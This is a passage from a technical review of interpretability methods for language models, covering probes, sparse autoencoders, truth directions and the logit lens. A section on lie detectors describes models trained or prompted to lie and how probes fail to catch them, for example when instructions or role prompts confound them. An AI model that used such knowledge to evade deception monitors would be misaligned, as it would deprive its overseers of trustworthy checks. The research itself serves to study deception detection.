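Gurnee and Tegmark also pointed out that a linear probe could succeed even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country. A latitude probe can add these directions up, weighting "is in France" by the latitude of France and "is in Kenya" by that of Kenya. It will put every place at the centre of its country and get a high score, but the geography will be in the probe's weights. To test for this, they trained probes with one country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted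 position was. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others but not at the right coordinates. They considered this weak evidence for a real map.

A re-analysis in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes the country explanation look considerably stronger. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For year of death, knowing the century is enough for a score that rounds to 1.00, and within centuries the correlation was 0.12.

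Barenholtz also ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave scores of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Ambiguous names accounted for some of the gap to Llama-2. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places of the same name, scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B scored about 0.9 and 0.82. It also located places more precisely, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448 for the static vectors. When Barenholtz removed all information about countries from Llama-2-7B's activations, a new probe could still partly order places within a country, with correlations of about 0.5.

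There is a theoretical reason to expect a rough map in word vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that if how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, then training on these frequencies makes the places' coordinates linearly decodable. The same holds for dates. On this account, the linear structure is real and probes detect it correctly, but a model can have it without reasoning about geography.

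In some of the data, the spelling of a place name helps predict its location. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) predicted coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names, without a language model. This scored 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the US, well below the published probes, but 0.33 for New York City, about the same as the probe on the largest Llama-2 model. New York names often contain a borough or a street number, so the probe's score there is not evidence of a city map inside the model.

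### The Othello board

The board game Othello offers a stricter test, because the position on the board is not written in the input. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between two of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. The Othello transformer mentioned earlier, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves such as "A4", without being given the rules or shown a board. Non-linear probes recovered the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this left open the possibility that the probes themselves had computed the board from the moves.

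*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) resolved most of this doubt by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". Let *m* be +1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc is then *m* × *t*, with +1 for black. A non-linear probe can compute this product, but no dot product can, even if the activation contains *m* and *t* along separate directions.

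With the old labels, linear probes reached at most 75% accuracy, not far above the 62% from guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. With the new labels, they reached 91% even at the earliest layer. Nanda and colleagues also used the new directions to edit the model's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

Pranjal Garg checked how much of this accuracy comes from the list of moves alone. A classifier based on who had placed each disc, ignoring all flips, got 80% with the black/white labels. The linear probe did worse, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, the same classifier got 81% and the linear probe got 99%. The Othello result has therefore held up better than the one on place and time. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the Othello result to models trained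 on variants of the game with different rules, and to models trained on two variants at once.

Researchers agree less on how much the model relies on the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that the model has simpler rules for positions with few empty squares. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained models on Othello and then fine-tuned them on small new tasks defined on the same games. The models played legal moves nearly every time, but what they learned on the new tasks did not follow the state of the board.

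### Learning a dictionary without labels

For the "mine" and "yours" directions, somebody had to think of the right labels first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without any labels. It is a small network that researchers train on millions of activations from one layer of a model. It has two steps:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

The first step computes *m* strengths from the activation, and the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, weighted by the strengths. This set of directions is the dictionary. Each entry, with its direction and its strength, is called a feature. The number of features is usually several times the length of the activation, and training chooses all the directions and weights to reduce

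loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second is smaller when the sum uses fewer and weaker features. Training could reduce this second term without changing the sum by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

Take the four cat and dog texts again, without labels. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild all four activations exactly, with strengths that add up to 6. If we replace (0, 1) with the direction of (1, 1), scaled to length 1, the total is only about 4.8. The penalty therefore favours the true directions of "cat" and "happy". But if the dictionary has room for a third feature, one for happy cats along (2, 1) lowers the total to about 4.7. The "cat" feature is then inactive whenever the cat is happy. This is a known problem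 in larger dictionaries, called feature absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead.

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common. A careful researcher then checks whether the description predicts where the feature is active in new texts, including texts where it is only weakly active.

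The best-known large-scale result comes from Templeton and others at Anthropic, who trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Lee and colleagues recount that one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and that increasing its strength shifted the model's answers towards the bridge. Other features corresponded to security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy and deception. The researchers did not need to collect examples of these concepts beforehand. These cases show that the method can find meaningful directions in a large commercial model, but they do not show what share of the model's concepts it finds.

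In Othello, where researchers know which features to look for, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board state, according to a research report cited in *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Linear probes could recover nearly the whole board from the same kind of model.

Later work changed how the network keeps the number of active features low. The penalty in the loss also shrinks the strengths of the right features, which worsens the reconstruction. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature. Google's Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, uses this design. According to Barez and colleagues, better reconstruction does not reliably make the features more useful for other tasks.

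More seriously, the dictionary depends on chance. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to appear in both runs, while rare ones tend not to. In theory, training can recover a unique set of true directions if they are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think the concepts in large language models probably overlap too much for that.

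### What each method needs and can miss

| Method | What the researcher must supply | What the direction is best for | What it can miss or mix in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled texts and a penalty | Telling labelled groups apart | The concept's own direction, if other concepts overlap with it; anything without a label |
| Mean difference | Labelled texts, ideally in matched pairs | Describing how the groups differ on average | Mixes in anything else that differs between the groups |
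| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations, a dictionary size, a limit on active features, and an interpretation of each feature | Exploring a layer without a list of concepts | Rare concepts, and cases that a narrower feature has absorbed |

Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes for concepts that the researcher can already name and label, because these methods are more direct. They see sparse autoencoders as a way to discover which features exist. Researchers can also use each method to check the other. For example, a probe for "starts with S" may respond strongly to a word while the corresponding dictionary feature is inactive. If another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe, absorption is the likely cause.

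## How a probe can succeed when the model does not represent the concept

If a probe scores 95% on new examples, the activations contain information that predicts the label, but the model may not represent the concept the label names. The probe may have learned to compute the label itself from other information in the activations. The words in the text may be enough to predict the label, in which case a probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights might score almost as well. Or the model may represent another property that usually accompanies the label.

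### Fitting random labels

Suppose we record an activation of 4,096 numbers for each of 2,000 texts and label the texts "true" or "false" by tossing a coin. A linear probe can learn these labels without a single mistake. Write *y*ᵢ = 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The probe classifies every text correctly if

*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ for every text *i*

This is a system of 2,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, which are the probe's 4,096 weights and its threshold *b*. Such a system has a solution whatever the right-hand sides are, unless the activations depend on each other in a special way. A flat boundary in *d* dimensions can separate any labelling of *d* + 1 points in general position, which in the plane means three points that don't lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. In the other two, opposite corners have the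 same label and adjacent corners have different ones. The colour of anOthello disc follows this pattern when we plot "mine or yours" against whose turn it is.

A linear probe can still fit many of the possible labellings of more than *d* + 1 points. A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that it can fit exactly half of them when there are 2(*d* + 1) points, which is 8,194 texts for our activations. Many datasets are much smaller. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained some of their probes on 1,116 statements, with activations of 4,096 numbers. Those probes could probably have fitted any labels, so their training accuracy is no evidence about the model.

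Researchers usually check that a probe has not just memorised random labels by testing it on new examples. Poulis and colleagues held back 478 statements for this. A probe that has learned nothing will get about half right, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Someone who tries all 32 layers and reports the best result should therefore expect an accuracy of up to about 55% by chance.

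Some researchers also train a probe on random labels as a control. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations on multiple-choice questions. A probe that combined activations from many positions reached 88%, against 32% for a linear probe. The stronger probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, and the paper concludes that it reads out information rather than doing extra computation. This conclusion seems too strong, because if each example gets its own random label, there is no rule to carry over to new examples and even a very powerful probe will fail. The control can catch leaks between training and test data, but it can't detect a probe that works out the answer from other information in the activations.

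### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure what a probe can do by itself, we need random labels that it can carry over to new examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to make them. They were studying whether ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, represents parts of speech such as noun and verb. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. The model can't have represented these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined

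selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real tags. But the large hidden-layer probe can learn almost any list of words and tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the activations already contained the part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is stronger evidence, though that probe also memorised a good deal. The two probes also made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probe often labelled singular names as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate evidence that a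 word is plural and that it is a name, which a linear probe is less able to do.

Making the hidden layer smaller, penalising large weights and using less training data all raised selectivity for some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, mostly didn't help, although it was then the most popular way to constrain probes.

Two papers criticise selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its random tag in the control task never changes. The best solution to the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it a poor match for a real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. A probe that works by prompting the model got 74% on random tags, only 20 points below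 its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone, since the activations at least supply the identity of the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the length, in bits, of the message needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe, or one that needs many examples, makes the message longer. According to the paper, this measure gives sensible results without the careful choice of probe settings that selectivity requires.

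More recent work adapts the random labels to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain do so more often, so a probe could score well by telling early from late. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between activation and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

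### Networks with random weights

Even a simple, selective probe may recover only information that was already in the input. Suppose a probe can read a concept from a word's embedding, and a network multiplies that embedding by a random invertible matrix. This only changes the coordinates, so an adjusted probe can read the concept just as well. An untrained transformer can similarly preserve much of its input, though it isn't simply an invertible matrix.

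Hewitt and Liang tested probes on an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe on its activations identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. Probes on the first and second layers of the trained model scored 97.2% and 96.6%, so training those layers appears to have added less than one point. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, probes scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% and 84.5% on the trained layers. A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't show how much training added unless it is compared with the accuracy on an untrained network.

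Comparing a trained layer with an untrained network can also make the trained layer look worse than it is. The probe on the second layer beat the probe on the untrained network by only 0.3 points on parts of speech, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network depended heavily on recognising individual words. Individual words were harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe there must have used something the model had learned.

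Sparse autoencoders face the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the open Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They failed only when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new noise every time the word appeared, so that words no longer had consistent vectors.

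In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features still mostly responded to one word or a few. A feature for the word "spider" is easy to describe accurately, even if the network has learned nothing about spiders. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that high interpretability scores show learning, but not a reason to dismiss every feature that a dictionary finds.

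Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether individual features match known concepts. In one version, however, the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In thousands of dimensions, this still allows a direction to align substantially with a concept. For example, adding 0.8 of the random direction to 0.6 of a perpendicular concept direction gives a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept.

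Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew the true directions. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, some used much more often than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them frequent ones, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type, top-k autoencoders, found 43% of the directions.

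A baseline can also leave out the network, as with the static word vectors and letter sequences that did surprisingly well at locating places. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires such a baseline for one of its datasets, on moral judgements. The probe on the activations must score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that predicts the label from weighted word counts. Word counts ignore word order, so this is still a fairly weak test.

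### When a cue agrees with the label

A probe can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong property. Suppose a surface cue, such as a famous name, appears in 450 of 500 true statements and 50 of 500 false ones. A probe that detects only the cue will score 90% on these statements, and also on new statements from the same source, because the cue follows the same pattern there.

| Test set | True statements with the cue | False statements with the cue | Accuracy of a probe that reads only the cue |
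|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training set | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| Cue independent of truth | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% |
| Cue reversed | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 10% |

The reversed set is especially useful because a score far below chance is hard to explain by noise or difficulty. Such a score suggests that the probe has found a real property whose correlation with the label is reversed in this set.

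But a drop to 50% doesn't show that the model fails to represent truth. Suppose the activations also contain a truth signal that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the cue. The most accurate probe for this training set weights each signal by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the cue and log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 for the truth signal. It follows the cue whenever the two disagree, so it makes the same decisions as a probe that uses only the cue. A new probe trained on statements where the cue is independent of truth can reach 80%.

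Mean differences pick up such cues too, as in the happy cats example. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) suggests judging a mean difference by its squared length divided by the total variance within the two groups. In artificial data, this ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. But the other concepts in that data varied independently of the label. A cue that accompanies the label makes the mean difference longer, so it could raise the ratio while moving the mean difference away from the true direction.

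### Truth directions and negation

Researchers have looked for a truth direction partly in the hope of detecting lies, by comparing what a model writes with what its activations indicate is true. Such a direction is hard to identify because true statements also tend to be more probable, more widely believed and more acceptable as answers than false ones.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, June 2023) applied an earlier method of Azaria and Mitchell's to a 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The probes, small networks with three hidden layers, were 69% to 97% accurate on new topics, although the best result was for capitals, which overlapped with training statements about cities. On scientific facts, they were 81–83% accurate. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated those statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun",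 accuracy fell to 37–41%, below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in simple sentences.

Marks and Tegmark responded a few months later with cleaner data, using short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements separated along the main directions in which the activations varied. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on translations such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'nose'". The two kinds of sentence have hardly any words in common, so a surface cue is unlikely to explain the result.

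Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes measured probability. For statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the statement. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. They trained other probes on texts that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on the datasets where probable statements tend to be false, so probability alone can't explain the success of the truth probes. Their interventions separated truth from probability less clearly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a probability direction made the model treat false translations as true almost as effectively as adding a truth direction from the city statements,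 perhaps because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation dataset. They also concede that their statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Why would a probe fail on negation so badly that it falls below chance? Bürger and others proposed a simple model in 2024. Let *t* be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let *p* be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Apart from what doesn't depend on truth, the activation is

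*h* = *t* *g* + *t* *p* *q*

where *g* is a general truth direction and *q* a second direction that changes sign with "not". A plausible interpretation of *q* is association: Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent how closely "Paris" and "France" go together, which predicts truth in affirmative sentences and falsehood in negated ones.

Among affirmative statements, the true and false ones differ along *g* + *q*. If *g* and *q* are perpendicular and we apply a probe along *g* + *q* to a negated statement, the score is

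(*g* + *q*) · (*t* *g* − *t* *q*) = *t* (‖*g*‖² − ‖*q*‖²)

The probe works only when *g* is longer than *q*. When *q* is longer, the probe gets every negated statement wrong, and when they are equally long, the score is zero. A mean difference over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *q* and leaves *g*, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better after training on statements together with their opposites.

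Poulis and colleagues found all three cases in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and *g* for 10%, and probes trained on affirmative city statements ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards. At layer 12 the shares were equal. In the middle layers *g* accounted for more than *q*, and the same kind of probe transferred well. Bürger and others had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues consider the two-dimensional representation of truth a temporary stage in the model's processing.

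This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where *g* should dominate. The cause may be the hidden layers of their probes, or the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues report that this paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to benchmark questions. Marks and Tegmark had already found better transfer in larger models. Together, these results suggest that the negation problem is specific to particular models, layers and training sets, and that a careful researcher can often solve it.

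### Harder statements and other prompts

The truth direction does worse with changes larger than negation. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." On lists of five cities, its AUROC was 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so those activations did contain information about truth, but largely along a different direction. For equations, probes worked well with one operation, as in 37 + 15 = 52. With two or three operations, the activations for true and false equations increasingly overlapped. The harder statements were also longer. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's answers, so we don't know whether the model could solve these problems.

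The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. When the question "Is the following correct?" was put before statements about cities, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. The question also helped probes trained on arithmetic to transfer to facts about cities. Researchers who use different prompts can therefore report directions that look unrelated even though both work.

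*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that models have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. A probe may find either kind, depending on its training data. In the paper's interventions, the domain-specific directions changed the model's behaviour more effectively than the general ones. One possible explanation it considers is that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, so a monitor can read it even though the model uses only the specific directions. Training after the initial next-token stage also moved the representation of sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, further from those of other kinds of falsehood.

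One experiment suggests why a truth direction might form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised the individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true from false along a line, because the truth of one statement helps to predict the next. But in such text, truth is also a sign of a reliable source, so a direction learned this way might represent the reliability of the source as much as the truth of the statement.

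### What lie detectors measure

This matters when a model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say, then tested eight linear probes from earlier work.

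In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others hardly changed. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs would not help someone identify false answers, though one could argue that it correctly detects what the character holds true.

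To find out what the probes had learned, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicted with a property that usually accompanies it and that the probes might have learned instead. In one, examples in the prompt made the wrong answer more likely. In another, the model played a character who privately believed something false. In the third, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. For instance, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

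| Probe | Truth against likelihood | Truth against a character's belief | Truth against obeying the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true and false statements in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Trained on pairs of honest and dishonest chat replies | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Trained by von Klinski and colleagues to avoid the three companions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

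The probe in the first row, which is based on Marks and Tegmark's approach, passes the likelihood test perfectly. This supports their claim to have found something other than probability. But the probe ranks the answers almost backwards when the right answer disobeys an instruction. Seven of the eight earlier probes also scored below chance on this test. The other one scored 0.96, but it scored 0.00 on the test with a character's belief, so its high score here is not reassuring.

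Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on the same statements as the first one, plus facts about chemical elements and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect scores are unsurprising, since they designed this data to separate truth from the properties that had accompanied it. Its score of 0.98 on the role-playing answers is better evidence, since the true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

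How researchers get a model to lie also affects how well lie detectors work. *Did you lie* compares models prompted to lie with 13 models trained to lie. The detectors improved with more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. An instruction to lie may itself leave a trace that a probe can learn, and models trained to lie don't need that instruction.

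### Checks for a probe result

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised its examples | Test on new topics and sentence forms, and choose the layer on separate data | High accuracy only on examples that resemble the training set |
| The probe learned the task itself | Train it on random labels that follow the suspected shortcut, such as one label per word | Nearly the same accuracy as on the real labels |
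| The input gives the answer away | Run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, and a classifier on the text alone | A small margin over either |
| The probe reads a companion property | Test where the companion is independent of the label, and where it is reversed | A drop to chance, or below it |
| The direction belongs to one setting | Repeat with other layers, prompts and levels of difficulty | Accuracy that depends on one particular choice |

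The check for properties that occur alongside the concept is the hardest to complete, because a researcher can only test the ones that come to mind. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' special datasets, but it scored 0.17 on the role-playing answers. The researchers infer that the probe was detecting another property that they had not identified.

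A probe that passes every check in the table is good evidence that the concept can be decoded in the tested settings. Showing that the model uses the concept would take an intervention, such as erasing the direction.

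## The logit lens and the tuned lens

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a concept in advance and label examples of it. A Bau Lab course page on interpretability methods lists this as a weakness of probes and introduces lenses as a more direct way to look at activations. A lens is a fixed map from one layer's activation to a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads the few highest-scoring tokens as a description of the activation. The same lens can return "spider" for one text and "Mars" for another without labeled examples of either. However, a concept that takes several tokens to write has no score of its own, because the lens scores only single tokens.

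### Applying the output step early

The first such method for GPT-style models was the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the model's usual output step to the activation *h* from an earlier layer, with *W*ᵤ for the unembedding matrix:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

The logit lens requires no training. The last activation is *h* plus everything that later layers add, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

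Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each activation has two numbers, and we ignore normalisation. The rows of the unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "spider", (0, 2) for "8" and (−1, −1) for "the". On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the activation halfway through the model is (1, 0.5). Later layers add (−0.5, 1.5), so the final activation is (0.5, 2).

| Activation | Scores for "spider", "8", "the" | Probabilities |
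|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, (1, 0.5) | 2, 1, −1.5 | 72%, 26%, 2% |
| Last layer, (0.5, 2) | 1, 4, −2.5 | 5%, 95%, 0.1% |

The lens reads "spider" in the middle, although the model answers "8".

On real text, nostalgebraist mostly saw guesses about the next token. In one example, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" for some layers. The model's final prediction was a comma, but the text continued with "billion". The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland".

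A word can be missing from the top of the list even though the model has stored it. In one test, the model correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but "plasma" rose to the top only in the last few layers. At the word's first occurrence, "plasma" kept a fairly high rank through many layers, and nostalgebraist suggested that the model might preserve rare words this way to copy them later. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the same warning about the logit lens and adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

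### Do all layers use the same coordinates?

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the logit lens assumes a concept has the same direction in an early layer as at the output. Suppose this assumption fails because one layer in the example turns the activation by 180 degrees, from (1, 0.5) to (−1, −0.5), and the next layer turns it back. The model's answer stays the same, but a logit lens applied between the two layers gives "the" a probability of 90% and "spider" only 3%.

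According to nostalgebraist, training tends not to produce models like this for two reasons. First, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer that adds nothing leaves every direction unchanged, whereas turning *h* into −*h* requires adding exactly −2*h*. Second, weight decay penalises the squares of the weights during training. If one layer makes a change with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1, but if four layers each make a quarter of the change, the penalty is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The penalty is therefore lower for many small changes than for one large one.

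Neither reason guarantees that layers share coordinates. Only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix, and earlier ones can store a concept along any direction that the next computation can use. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the covariance matrices of activations at different layers of Pythia 12B. Matrices from layers farther apart were less similar. They also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the last layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses.

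### Results across model families

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it failed on several later models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

They also found that the lens systematically favoured some tokens. To measure this, they averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's output, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of averages. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes. A word can therefore appear near the top of the lens's predictions because the lens favours it in every text.

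*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often the logit lens ranked the correct next token first. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for each kind of question.

| Question | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 + 5 = " | 69% | 99.5% | 70% | 94% |
| "Paris is the capital of" | 28% | 68% | 54% | 59% |
| "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 71% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
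| "The opposite of hot is" | 51% | 72% | 65% | 50% |
| "hot is to cold as big is to" | 45% | 42% | 77% | 39% |

The best layer was always in the last quarter of the model. In Gemma, the lens never recovered the answer in layers 0 to 15 for any of the five kinds of question. The model may not have computed the answer by then, so this needn't be a fault of the lens. Billa argues that the information was often there in a non-linear form, because a small network trained to correct the activations got 91% of the sequences right at layer 5. But a network with a hidden layer could have learned from its own training that Thursday follows Wednesday, which is the same problem that affects non-linear probes.

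Models also differ in how their predictions develop from layer to layer. DoLa, a technique meant to make models more truthful, favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer, as read by the logit lens, and the last one. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried it on ten models from seven families in *Steering off Course*. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of probability given to true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 for Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 for Pythia. It made no difference for Mistral, OLMo and Llama 3, and it lowered the share from 0.63 to 0.46 for the largest Qwen 2 model.

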